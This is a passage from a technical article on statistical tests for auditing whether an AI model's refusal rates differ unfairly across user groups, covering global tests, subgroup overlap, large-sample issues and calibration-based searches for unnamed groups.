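- **Another kind of regression.** Wüthrich shows that the balance property generally fails if the model uses a scale other than the log-odds, such as the probit scale. But the intercept's score residual then includes an extra weight, and the likelihood equation sets the sum of the *weighted* residuals to zero in each group. T is still zero.
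- **Shrinking the group terms.** With a ridge penalty of (λ/2)Σβ², which pulls the β's towards zero, the equation becomes Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = λβ. T is no longer exactly zero, but it is only the part of the difference that the penalty kept out of the model, so the test loses power instead of failing outright.
- **Testing on new data.** *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) fits a Poisson regression to workers' compensation claims, with gender among the predictors. On the data used for fitting, the errors sum to exactly zero for women and for men. On new claims, which average about 13,000, the two groups contribute 105 and 20 to the average error. These sums aren't zero, but they are small because the model has already learned how claims differ by gender. A level test on new data would show whether the gap had *changed* since the fitting, not whether it exists.

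A p-value of exactly 1 should make an auditor suspicious, but the problem is harder to notice if the model contains only some of the traits. If an auditor adds language "as a control" and then tests all six traits, the p-value will look ordinary, but the test can no longer detect a difference between languages. If the model has separate terms for age and language but none for their combination, the test can still detect that older Portuguese speakers fare worse than the two terms predict.

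For a level test, the auditor should leave out every trait under examination and include only what would justify a difference in refusals, such as the type of task. Any difference that the model's terms explain won't count against the system, so choosing the terms is partly a judgement about fairness. The effect test still works when the model includes group terms, because the likelihood equation for a group's main effect makes the sum of y − p zero within the group but doesn't force the sum of (y − p)(z − π) to be zero. An auditor who wants to test for both kinds of difference therefore needs one model with the group terms and one without.

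### What an operator can randomise

A company can randomize several things to serve as the treatment z. Whether the model refuses can also serve as z, but it varies without the company randomizing it. The meanings of δ and the effect difference depend on which z is used.

| What varies | What the average effect δ measures | What a global effect test examines |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the new version refuses more often overall | Whether it changes refusals more for some groups |
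| Safety filter | How many refusals the filter adds | Whether it adds more for some groups |
| Identity signal in otherwise equal requests | Whether the signal alone changes the response | Whether the response to the signal depends on the task or on other traits |
| Whether the model happens to refuse | Whether a refusal makes users leave | Whether it makes some groups leave more often |

Comparing **model versions** is the closest match to a trial, because companies already run such experiments. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes testing candidate models for a programming assistant against the model then in use, each time on a new random sample of eligible users. An auditor who knew those users' traits could run the global effect test on the same data. The treatment in these experiments is a model together with its settings in the user's editor,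 so the test couldn't separate their effects. The developers tried many candidates and caution that their significance levels don't control false positives across the whole search. A global test covers many traits in one experiment, but it doesn't correct for running many experiments.

Researchers have already studied whether product changes affect users unevenly. *Interpretable Assessment of Fairness During Model Evaluation* (2020) considers a product launched in several countries, estimates the effect in each, and groups countries with similar effects. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) compares the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality from economics, between users with and without a change, and applies this comparison to thousands of experiments. Like the trial test, both methods look for changes that widen or narrow gaps and do not detect gaps that the change leaves alone.

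A staged release may not be random. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe features that reach eligible subscribers on particular plans first, with access in managed workspaces depending on the workspace's settings. If a company gave a new version to all its paying users and none of its free users, π would be 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. The centred indicator z − π would be zero for everyone, and so would every treatment residual. Such a release can't show whether the version affects the two groups differently, however many users it reaches. An auditor who used the overall share of ½ for π would get a number that mixes the effect of the version with the difference between the groups.

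**A safety filter** allows a more useful inference because it can be compared with having no filter. Suppose the assistant refuses 12% of free users' requests with the filter and 9% without it, compared with 4% and 3% for paying users. The filter adds 3 percentage points for free users and 1 for paying users, so it accounts for 2 points of the 8-point gap between the groups, and the rest of the gap has other causes.

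Switching off a filter at random means answering some requests that the company considers dangerous. Kireyev makes this point about experiments on refusal in general, and adds that the variation is in those risky requests. Businesses that build on another company's model usually can't adjust its refusals anyway. They could switch providers for some users, but this would change the quality, style, speed and cost of the answers along with the refusals. One way to avoid answering dangerous requests is to randomise a *stricter* filter, though this causes some unnecessary refusals. Another is to run a candidate filter on every request without enforcing its decisions, and record what it would have blocked. This gives both outcomes for each request, so the auditor doesn't need randomisation to measure what the filter adds.

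With **identity signals**, the signal takes the place of the treatment. If the auditor sends the same requests with and without a sign that the user is Portuguese, a higher refusal rate with the sign is itself a finding of unequal treatment, and it appears in δ, the average effect. The assistant would pass a global effect test if it refused supposed Portuguese users more often by the same amount on every task, so here the auditor should look at δ first.

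In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put one of eight self-descriptions, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", before each of 30 requests for career advice. GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1-70B refused none of them, although GPT-4 hedged more with younger men. The researchers conclude that access was equal, but no refusals in 30 requests is compatible with a true refusal rate of nearly 10% for any one description, and harmless career questions rarely provoke refusals anyway. A test of refusals also needs y to vary, and here every y is zero.

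*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of signal: features from which a model can infer who the user is, the style a user has built up over past conversations, and facts the user states outright. It notes that some signals of social position also give context relevant to the task, in which case a different answer may be better.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four ways of signalling race: first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements. They sent three models 14.8 million prompts, which also covered gender, asking for medical, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave racial differences in clearly opposite directions. An audit using only one signal would have disagreed with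 the majority of signals about a third of the time. This is partly because the models often didn't pick up the signal. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black 99% of the time after an explicit statement, at most 36% of the time after a name, and less than 2% of the time after an earlier conversation.

The models could also react to the wording without guessing the user's race. OLMo2-7B never identified writers of African American English as Black, but of the three models, its answers differed most between African American English and standard English. Randomising a signal therefore gives a sound estimate of the effect of that signal. To draw conclusions about a group of real users, the auditor also needs to know which signals its members send and how often.

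Systems that learn from a user's history complicate an audit, because users who differ in age or gender usually behave differently as well. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) audited the platform X by giving several accounts the same AI agent and persona and varying only the age, gender or location visible to the platform. This design isolates the platform's response to those attributes, but it deliberately leaves out differences that arise because groups behave differently.

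The model's own randomness supplies the treatment in Kireyev's study, which compares how often users sent another message after the model refused or answered nearly identical requests. This comparison can show whether refusals do more harm to some users than to others, but not whom the model refuses. For GPT-4o, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample with additional risky requests. The model was the same in both, so the effect of a refusal depended partly on who was using the model and for what.

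### Logs without random assignment

Kireyev's results also show how misleading a simple comparison can be when the treatment isn't randomly assigned. Users of the chatbot Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue if it refused their request than if it answered. After adjustment for the content and riskiness of the requests, the difference was only about 3 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. People who sent risky requests tended to leave early however the chatbot replied, so the simple comparison overstated the effect of refusals.

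Such an adjustment needs similar requests that had different outcomes, and some logs have few of them. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, and nearly half of all risky requests had an estimated chance of refusal above 90%. Kireyev couldn't get a precise estimate for this model. Models with very strict and predictable refusals can therefore be among the hardest to study this way, even though an auditor might most want to examine them.

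If an auditor with an ordinary log uses the date of a model update as the treatment, with z = 0 before it and z = 1 after, the effect of the update is mixed with other changes over the same weeks, such as who uses the system and what they ask. In Kireyev's largest samples, the overall refusal rate tripled during collection. (Adjusting for the date hardly changed his estimates, because he was studying the effect of refusals and not their frequency.) If a school term started in the week of an update, refusals might rise among young users for reasons unrelated to the new version, and the effect test would still show an effect difference.

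Centring is also less reliable in such a log because the auditor has to estimate π from the recorded traits. If the estimate is wrong for some group, part of that group's level difference can end up in its treatment residuals, as it does in a trial with an uncentred indicator.

The level test is less affected by the move to auditing, because it never used a treatment. Auditors can't randomly assign users an age or a first language, but they don't need to in order to establish that the assistant refuses free users more often than paying ones. Only the reason for the difference is uncertain. Morosini and colleagues point out that it is valid to compare users who differ in both identity and behaviour, but that the comparison mixes the system's response to who the users are with its response to what they do. The 8-point gap for free users could come from a stricter filter on the free plan or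 from riskier requests, and the intercept residuals would look the same in both cases.

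## When does one global test detect more than many group comparisons?

The quadratic statistic detects more than separate comparisons with a Bonferroni correction when many groups each differ a little, but less when a single group differs a lot. The maximum statistic behaves much like the separate comparisons, and its advantage over them comes mostly from groups that overlap.

### Twenty groups that don't overlap

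Suppose the assistant's 48,000 users come from 20 countries, with 2,400 users in each, and the auditor compares each country's refusal rate with a fixed benchmark of 4%. The standard error of a country's rate is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,400), or 0.4 percentage points. Dividing each country's deviation from 4% by 0.4 points gives a standardised deviation Z, which varies roughly normally with a standard deviation of 1. The 20 values of Z are independent because nobody belongs to two countries. (The standard error grows slightly with the refusal rate, which the calculation below ignores.)

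With a Bonferroni correction, the auditor reports a country if its p-value is below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which means a Z above 3.02 or below −3.02. Suppose that one country has a true refusal rate of 5.4%, which is 3.5 standard errors too high, and the other 19 are at exactly 4%. The deviating country's Z then varies around 3.5 and exceeds 3.02 about 68% of the time. Each of the other 19 has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of reporting at least one country is

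1 − 0.317 × 0.9975¹⁹ = 0.70

The quadratic statistic is the sum of the 20 squared Z's. If no country deviates, it follows a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, which averages 20 and exceeds 31.4 5% of the time. True deviations raise the average by the sum of their squares, called the *noncentrality parameter*. Here it is 3.5² = 12.25, so the statistic averages 32.25, barely above the cut-off of 31.4. The test therefore rejects only about 50% of the time.

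The global test instead detects more when all 20 countries deviate by one standard error, for example if ten have a true rate of 4.4% and ten have 3.6%. Each country has a 2.15% chance of exceeding the Bonferroni cut-off, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9785²⁰ = 0.35. The noncentrality parameter is 20 × 1² = 20, so the quadratic statistic averages 40 and the global test rejects about 78% of the time.

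The first four rows below keep the noncentrality parameter at 12.25 and spread it over more and more countries.

| Countries that deviate | Deviation of each, in standard errors | In percentage points | Power of Bonferroni comparisons | Power of quadratic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.47 | 0.99 | 52% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.7 | 37% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 22% | 50% |
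| 20 | 1 | 0.4 | 35% | 78% |

The quadratic test's power depends only on the sum of squared deviations, so it stays the same however that sum is spread across groups. Bonferroni comparisons detect a difference only if at least one group's deviation is large enough on its own. With 20 groups, the two methods have about equal power when two groups deviate.

An auditor who doesn't know which pattern to expect can run both the global test and the group comparisons, giving each method a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. This detects the single country at least 62% of the time and the 20 small deviations at least 68% of the time. Running both has less power than the better method in each case, but avoids the 35% and 50% detection rates of the worse one.

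### Thousands of groups

The choice of test matters more as the number of groups grows. If the 5,399 groups in the company's log were independent, Bonferroni comparisons would have an even chance of detecting a single deviating group if it were about 4.4 standard errors from the benchmark. For the quadratic test, the deviation would have to be about 13 standard errors, because the test adds up the noise from all the other groups. If instead every group deviated by 0.18 standard errors, the quadratic test would have an even chance of rejecting, while the Bonferroni comparisons would flag any group only about 6% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

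Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) worked out the general theory in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*. The quadratic test can detect a single deviation among p groups only if the deviation grows in proportion to p^(1/4), while the maximum statistic requires only about √(2 log p). The quadratic test is close to the best possible when at least about √p groups deviate, and the maximum statistic is when no more than about p^(1/4) do. For 5,399 groups, these limits are about 73 and 9 groups.

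Between the two limits, a method called *higher criticism* does better than either approach. For each possible threshold, it compares the number of deviations above the threshold with the number expected by chance. Among 5,399 independent comparisons, chance would produce about 15 deviations of more than 3 standard errors. Finding 40 would be strong evidence of a difference somewhere, even if no single deviation were large enough to pass a Bonferroni correction.

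These limits hold for very large p, so they are only a rough guide for a real audit. They also assume the groups aren't too strongly correlated, but groups built from combinations of the same six traits often are.

### Why overlap favours the maximum statistic

For the 20 separate countries, the maximum statistic is the largest of the 20 comparisons. Its exact cut-off is 3.016, compared with 3.023 for Bonferroni, so using it as a global test gives practically the same power as making the 20 comparisons with a Bonferroni correction.

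When groups share most of their users, false positives tend to occur in several groups at once. The Bonferroni correction ignores this overlap, but a permutation test accounts for it. The permutation test therefore sets a lower cut-off for the maximum statistic, which makes real differences easier to detect.

The amount of overlap determines how much there is to gain. Bornkamp, Lu and Bretz (2026), in *Assessment of evidence against homogeneity in exhaustive subgroup treatment effect plots*, give a formula for the correlation between two subgroups' estimates, when each is measured as a difference from the overall average:

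ρ = (Nᵢⱼ/(NᵢNⱼ) − 1/N) / √((1/Nᵢ − 1/N)(1/Nⱼ − 1/N))

Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the sizes of the two groups, Nᵢⱼ is the number of people in both, and N is the total number of people. Bornkamp and colleagues derive the formula for pseudo-outcomes, but the derivation needs only independent values with the same variance σ². The averages of two groups share Nᵢⱼ values, so their covariance is σ²Nᵢⱼ/(NᵢNⱼ). Subtracting the overall average from both reduces this covariance by σ²/N, which gives the numerator. The denominator comes from the variance of a single group's difference from the overall average, σ²(1/Nᵢ − 1/N). The formula also applies to the residuals in a level test if the model predicts the same refusal rate for everyone, because the residuals then have the same variance.

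In the company's log, it gives the following correlations:

- **Portuguese speakers and older Portuguese speakers.** If 1,200 of the 2,400 Portuguese speakers are older, the correlation is 0.70.
- **Portuguese speakers and another language group.** If the other group has 9,600 users and nobody belongs to both, the correlation is −0.11. The groups share no users, but both contribute to the overall average.
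- **Two unrelated traits.** If new accounts are equally common among Portuguese speakers and everyone else, the correlation between the estimates for new accounts and Portuguese speakers is zero.
- **Paying and free users.** The correlation is −1, because any excess of refusals in one group is a shortfall in the other.

Subscription type and account age each have two categories, so each trait's two groups give the same comparison. The log's 20 single-trait groups therefore make only 18 different comparisons, but the Bonferroni correction counts all 20, which makes it slightly stricter than necessary. The excess grows when the auditor adds combinations of traits, since every combination is part of several larger groups.

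### A simulation with 3,200 overlapping subgroups

Bornkamp and colleagues tested how much this matters in simulated trials with 500 patients and 30 traits. They divided each numerical trait into three ranges and formed every subgroup defined by one trait or a pair of traits. About 3,200 to 3,300 subgroups remained after they excluded those with fewer than 10 patients in either treatment arm. They simulated each of four scenarios 2,000 times, with and without a treatment effect that varied between patients, and used 500 shuffles per permutation test.

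When the treatment effect was the same for everyone, the permutation p-values were well calibrated, meaning that a p-value below 0.1 occurred about 10% of the time, one below 0.2 about 20%, and so on. The Bonferroni p-values were too large, and many were exactly 1, because the correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of subgroups and caps the result at 1. With 3,200 subgroups, any smallest p-value above about 0.0003 becomes 1. An auditor who gets a p-value of 1 can't tell whether the log contains no sign of a difference or a weak one.

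When the effect varied, the permutation test detected the variation more often than the Bonferroni comparisons did, and its p-values were generally lower. The Bonferroni comparisons did slightly better with pseudo-outcomes than with simple differences between group averages, probably because pseudo-outcomes adjust for chance imbalances in the patients' other traits.

Bornkamp and colleagues repeated the simulation with a minimum of 60 patients per arm, which left only 190 to 230 subgroups. All the methods then detected varying effects more often. An auditor may therefore gain power by dropping very small groups, but would miss any problem confined to one of them. With so few subgroups, the researchers could also calculate the p-value directly from the correlation formula by numerical integration. The results were almost identical to those from permutation, but the integration was too slow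 for 3,200 subgroups.

Their worked example shows how much subgroups can overlap. Like the earlier inflammation marker example, it uses synthetic trial data, here with 5,491 patients and 1,408 subgroups. Four of the five subgroups with the largest deviations are versions of the same one, patients with a body mass index above 32. The top two are the full group of 1,904 such patients and the 1,715 of them without gout. By the formula, these two estimates have a correlation of about 0.93, so they are close to a single finding.

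In this example the permutation cut-offs were only somewhat lower than Bonferroni's, and the gap narrowed for more extreme cut-offs. Bornkamp and colleagues suggest that the Bonferroni calculation relied on the normal distribution, which can underestimate how often very small subgroups produce extreme results. Refusals are rare, so this could be a serious problem in an AI audit. A group of 50 users with a true refusal rate of 4% will have seven or more refusals about once in 280 audits, but the normal distribution gives about once in 6,500. A Bonferroni correction based on normal p-values could therefore produce too many false alarms instead of too few. Shuffling the actual refusals avoids the normal approximation.

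There is similar evidence from outside trials. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) describes a method that repeatedly resamples an audit log with replacement to find the cut-off for the largest disparity. This method also accounts for overlap between groups and improves on Bonferroni. One version weights each group's disparity by the group's share of the records. The weighting makes it possible to search some infinite collections of groups, such as every possible age range, but reduces sensitivity to small groups.

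### Comparing the score-residual test with its rivals

Chen and colleagues compared global tests in simulated trials of the same size, with 500 patients, half of them treated, and 30 traits that imitated those in a real trial. They simulated measurements, yes-or-no outcomes, counts and survival times. In their four scenarios, the treatment effect

1. jumped when one trait passed a threshold,
2. rose steadily with one trait,
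3. was different only for patients who met two conditions, or
4. was different for patients who met either of two conditions.

They varied the strength of these patterns from zero to twice the level at which an ideal test, one that knew the pattern's true form, would detect the pattern 80% of the time with a 10% false-alarm rate. They repeated each setting 500 times.

The likelihood-ratio test, the most familiar method, compares models with and without interaction terms and usually gets its p-value from a chi-squared distribution. When the treatment effect did not vary, these p-values were too small for every type of outcome except normally distributed measurements. The test also produced some of the strongest apparent evidence when the effect did vary, but that is expected of a test whose p-values are too small when there is no variation. Simulating the reference distribution from the fitted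 model (the *parametric bootstrap*) fixed the problem.

Sur, Chen and Candès (2017), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, explain that for yes-or-no outcomes, the chi-squared distribution is accurate only when the model has few coefficients relative to the number of records. Otherwise, the test statistic tends to be larger than the distribution predicts. With 1,200 coefficients and 4,000 records, it is about 1.5 times too large. For a joint test of 20 coefficients, this would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 40%. Their theorem assumes normally distributed traits with no real effects and an outcome that is equally likely to be yes or no, so the factor will be different in a real log. The chi-squared distribution should be accurate for a model of the company's 48,000 records with one coefficient for each of 20 groups, but not for one with thousands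 of coefficients for combinations of traits. The score-residual test avoids fitting those coefficients.

The older partitioning method, with its Bonferroni correction, was slightly conservative. It was usually slightly less likely to detect an effect than the score-residual test, especially when the effect depended weakly on a continuous trait. Goeman's global test did worse than the score-residual test in scenarios 1 and 2 but slightly better in scenarios 3 and 4. Chen and colleagues conclude that no method was best in every scenario.

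The main comparison used the maximum statistic. When Chen and colleagues compared it with the quadratic statistic, the maximum generally did better, though by a smaller margin when two traits mattered. They point out that their simulations may favour the maximum statistic, because only one or two of the 30 traits ever affected the treatment effect. None of their scenarios tested many small effects, the case in which the quadratic statistic does better in the 20-country calculation.

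Both simulation studies have Bornkamp as an author and use the same four scenarios and data-generating software, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. Both test effect differences in trials, and neither measures the power of a level test on a log of AI requests, although the arithmetic of overlapping groups is the same.

Some evidence comes from a clinical trial analysed with a different global test. Panitumumab, a drug for advanced colorectal cancer, failed to show a benefit in the trial's whole population but looked promising in a subgroup defined by the tumour's KRAS gene. Sun, He and Hu (2022), in *An omnibus test for detection of subgroup treatment effects via data partitioning*, argue that the usual corrections for multiple testing tend to miss such effects. Their test, which searches many possible subgroups at once, found a significant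 subgroup effect in the trial's data. This is only one trial, and the subgroup was already suspected, so the result doesn't show how often the test would detect effects elsewhere.

### When the log has millions of records

Clinical trials usually have too few patients to detect differences between subgroups. A large AI service, by contrast, can have enough logged data for a test to detect differences too small to matter.

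Suppose ten of the 20 countries have a true refusal rate of 4.04% and the other ten have 3.96%. Each country then differs from the benchmark by 0.04 percentage points, or 4 refusals in every 10,000 requests. With 48,000 records, this difference is a tenth of a standard error, and the quadratic test rejects only slightly more than 5% of the time. With 4.8 million records, the standard error is ten times smaller, so each country deviates by one standard error and the power is again 78%. With 48 million records, the test is almost certain to reject.

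At 4.8 million records, the Bonferroni comparisons would flag a country only 35% of the time. The quadratic statistic's main advantage in a small log is that it adds up small differences, but in a large log this makes it more likely to reject because of trivial ones.

Eloundou and colleagues, who replayed ChatGPT requests under different names, note that differences of less than 1% could be significant in their data even after a Bonferroni correction. In one significant result from a sample of 100,000 prompts, a language model judged the replies to female-sounding names more "positive and encouraging" in 50.3% of pairs, against 49.7% for male-sounding names. They caution that people might not notice such differences. *Too Big to Fail*, a commentary on research with large samples, found that many information systems papers relied only on a low p-value and the direction of the effect to support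 their hypotheses.

The difficulty comes from the null hypothesis, which is that the true refusal rates are exactly equal. Groups of real users ask about different things in different words, so their rates are almost never identical, and the auditor knows this before collecting any data. With enough records the test will reject, and the p-value then mostly reflects the number of records. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) makes the same criticism of audits of insurance and loan prices, where tests on large samples flag gaps well within acceptable limits and tests on small samples can miss real violations. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) notes that many fairness tests nevertheless use exact parity as the null hypothesis. Both papers propose testing against a tolerance instead, the largest difference the auditor is willing to treat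 as unimportant.

With more records, a test also becomes more sensitive to small errors in the auditor's model of what a fair system would do. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) simulated audits of decisions about people in different parts of a city. The decisions in every simulated city were fair but varied from place to place for legitimate reasons. A model that left out this variation wrongly flagged 11% of the cities with 400 records each, 16.4% with 800 and 21.4% with 1,600. The correct model wrongly flagged near 5% at all three sizes.

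Small samples remain a problem even in a huge log. With 4.8 million users, the 960 groups defined by all six traits would average 5,000 members, but dividing them further by 100 types of task would bring the average back to 50. The same audit can then reject equal treatment because of a trivial difference between two large groups and miss a doubled refusal rate in a small one.

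## Can the test detect an affected group that nobody named in advance?

An auditor can look for an unnamed group by using part of the log to find people whom the system seems to serve badly and checking the finding on the rest. The tests described so far compare only groups that the auditor lists in advance. No list can include every age range, length of request and combination of traits, and longer lists reduce statistical power. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, built a score test that searches one part of the data and checks the result on the other. They designed it for models that predict a probability, such as a patient's risk of dying, so an auditor would have to adapt it for refusals.

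### Calibration within a tolerance

A prediction model is *calibrated* for a group if its average predicted probability matches the event's actual rate in that group. If a model gives 200 patients an average risk of 20% and 40 of them die, it is calibrated for those patients. A model is *strongly calibrated* if this holds for every possible group. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) calls this practically unachievable, because the model would have to be fully correct given its inputs. A test of exact strong calibration therefore has the same problem in a large log as a test of exactly equal refusal rates.

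Feng and colleagues put a tolerance, δ, into the null hypothesis instead. If p̂(x) is the predicted probability for a person with characteristics x, and p₀(x) is the true one, the null hypothesis is that for everyone

|p̂(x) − p₀(x)| ≤ δ

With δ = 0.025, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% may have a true risk between 7.5% and 12.5%. If every person is within the tolerance, every group's average is too, so the hypothesis covers groups that nobody has thought of. The auditor can also allow a small share of people to fall outside the tolerance, so that the test targets only groups above a minimum size.

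Testing one direction at a time is simplest. To look for underestimated risks, let q(x) = p̂(x) + δ, capped at 1, which is the highest true risk that the null hypothesis allows.

### A running total of score residuals

Let h(x) be positive for people in a suspected group and zero for everyone else. Feng and colleagues call such a function a *detector*. They add θh(x) to the log-odds of q(x), so that a positive θ means the group's risk is above the allowed maximum. The derivative of a record's log-likelihood with respect to θ, taken at θ = 0, is

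s = (y − q(x)) × h(x)

This has the same form as the treatment residual, (y − p)(z − π), with the detector in place of the centred treatment indicator. If the null hypothesis is true, s averages zero or less for every detector. The test statistic is the largest average over a set of detectors:

T = max over h of (1/n₂) Σ (yᵢ − qᵢ) h(xᵢ)

The sum covers n₂ records that the auditor has set aside for testing. The detectors come from the other records, in these steps:

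1. Divide the log into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, fit several machine-learning models that predict the residual y − q from a person's characteristics. Call such a prediction ĝ(x).
3. Sort the test records from the highest ĝ to the lowest.
4. Go down the list, adding up (y − q) × ĝ, and note the highest total.
5. Do this for every residual model and keep the highest peak.
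6. Compare that peak with the peaks from simulated outcomes.

In one formula (without the division by n₂, which changes nothing in the comparison), this is

T = max over models and cut-offs γ of Σ (yᵢ − qᵢ) ĝ(xᵢ), over records with ĝ(xᵢ) ≥ γ

where γ is zero or more. Each cut-off marks off one possible group, and going down the list tries them all. Zeileis and Hornik's tests also follow a running total of score residuals, but they order the records by a single trait. Here the order comes from a prediction that can combine all of them.

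The invented example below has six test patients and one residual model.

| Patient | Predicted residual ĝ | Highest allowed risk q | Died | (y − q) × ĝ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.4 | yes | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.5 | yes | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.4 | yes | 0.18 | **0.68** |
| D | 0.20 | 0.5 | no | −0.10 | 0.58 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.2 | no | −0.02 | 0.56 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.2 | no | −0.01 | 0.55 |

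The total peaks at 0.68, which makes A, B and C the suspected group. To judge the peak, the auditor draws new outcomes in which each patient dies with probability q, and recomputes the running total. The new total reaches 0.68 only if A, B and C all die, so the p-value is the probability of that happening, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08. In a real audit, a computer estimates this probability from many simulated sets of outcomes.

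The simulation uses the highest risks that the null hypothesis allows, and lower risks can't produce higher peaks. Suppose each patient gets a random number between 0 and 1 and dies if it is below their risk. Anyone who dies at the true risk p₀ then also dies at the higher risk q, so no term in the sum is smaller in the simulation. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below its target for any number of records, provided they are independent. Bad residual models reduce the test's power but don't affect this guarantee.

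Splitting the log reduces the test's power. If half of the company's records go to training, the power to detect the Portuguese speakers' one-point difference falls from about 66% to about 41%, even if the residual models identify those speakers perfectly. Feng and colleagues recover some of this loss with cross-validation. They divide the log into four parts and test on each in turn, so every record counts towards the total. Their proof that this version controls false alarms applies only to large samples, but in their simulations it did so with as few as 100 records.

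Trying more residual models raises the required peak only slowly, with the logarithm of their number. Trying different kinds also helps. In the simulations, random forests (averages of many decision trees) were poor at auditing another random forest, which had already used most of the patterns that trees find easily. Kernel logistic regression, which fits smooth curves, found more of the remaining patterns.

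### A hospital's mortality model

Feng and colleagues applied the test to records from Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital. In each of 40 repetitions, they trained a random forest on 250,000 patients to predict death within a year, then audited it on 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 records with a tolerance of 0.025. The model used diagnoses as well as demographic variables, but in the audit they searched only for groups defined by demographics or predicted risk.

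The test for underestimated risks rejected in up to 100% of the repetitions, more than five times as often as the other methods. There was little evidence of overestimated risks. Two of the other methods adapted earlier tests that also train a model of the residuals on part of the data. One of them adds up the scores of everyone with a positive predicted residual, without searching for a cut-off. The cumulative sum, which Feng and colleagues introduced for this purpose, does better when only a small group has bad predictions, because the rest of the patients don't dilute the total.

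The running total in this audit rose steeply and then dropped, which suggests a small group with large errors. To find out who was in it, the researchers shuffled one variable at a time and measured how far the test statistic fell. It fell most when they shuffled age or predicted risk. They then plotted predicted against actual risk by age and found that the model underestimated risk for patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%.

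Nobody had named this group beforehand, but the p-value supports only the claim that some group is outside the tolerance. The description of the group came from looking at the data afterwards, so an auditor would want to check that description on new patients. The 40 repetitions also used data from the same hospital, so the 100% success rate does not estimate how often the test would succeed elsewhere.

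### Later uses and a related method

Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, used the test on the winning model of a 2020 melanoma-detection competition, with 10,982 images from the competition and 603 from a New York cancer centre. In every test, none of the simulated peaks reached the observed one. Apart from the model's own prediction, age was the most important variable. On the competition images, the peak was 127.33 for overestimated risks and 8.45 for underestimated ones, partly because many more images had predicted residuals in the first direction. This fits the model's large number of false positives.

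Dominique and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, so these rejections show only that the model is not perfectly calibrated, which was never in doubt. They do not show that any group's error is large enough to affect its care. Skin type did not stand out as a cause of miscalibration, but this is not very reassuring because the data included few patients with darker skin. The researchers also note that each test pointed to only one group, and that the method depends on residuals being predictable.

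A newer method learns its groups from the outcome instead of the model's errors. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort people into "pockets" whose members are similar in the characteristics that predict the outcome. They form the pockets on one sample and test them on another. In synthetic data based on an algorithm that selects patients for extra care, they detected no overall error, but the predictions were too low in the sickest pockets and too high in the others. Black patients were over-represented in a pocket where the predictions were too low for both Black and White patients, and the test also found a gap between the two groups within pockets.

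An auditor of refusals needs the same distinction between what a group asks for and how the assistant treats it, but neither Feng's test nor the level test makes it. Pockets, however, can miss errors unrelated to the outcome. In simulations where Modenesi and colleagues introduced such errors, groups learned from one model's residuals located them better than pockets did.

### Refusals come without a predicted probability

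A hospital's model outputs a predicted risk, p̂, for each patient, and the auditor compares it with what happened. An assistant answers or refuses without outputting a p̂, so the auditor has to fit a *reference rate*, the rate at which a fair assistant would refuse each request.

The simplest reference is one rate for everyone, such as the company's overall 4%. The auditor can also let the rate vary by type of task but, as in the level test, not by the traits under audit. The auditor then needs three sets of records: one to fit the reference, one to train the residual models, and one to run the test.

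Feng's version tests whether the model's predictions are right, while the version for refusals tests whether some people are refused more often than the auditor's reference allows. The false-alarm guarantee still holds for that question if the auditor fits the reference on separate records, but an inaccurate reference can now cause a rejection. If a task type has a true refusal rate of 4% and the auditor estimates it from 400 records, the standard error is about one percentage point. A fitted rate of 3% would then use up a one-point tolerance even if the system treated every group the same.

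The tolerance also has to be small enough for a rare outcome. The hospital study's 0.025 would let a group's refusal rate reach 6.5% against a reference of 4%, over 60% more. A tolerance of one percentage point allows up to 5%. The Portuguese speakers in the company's log have an observed rate of exactly 5%, so the auditor would have no reason to reject because of them.

Other null hypotheses don't need a reference model. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on audits that choose their test cases as they go, the null hypothesis is that every group above a minimum size meets a fixed standard. For refusals, the standard could be a maximum rate of 6% for any group that sends at least 1% of requests. This standard is easy to state, but a group that makes more dangerous requests could exceed the limit even if the assistant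 treated equivalent requests the same way.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, multiply the gap between each group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and require the product to stay below a limit. The product is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 for the Portuguese speakers, but only about 0.00004 for a group of 50 users with a refusal rate of 8%, twice the average. A limit that allows the first product would therefore also allow the second, despite the small group's high refusal rate.

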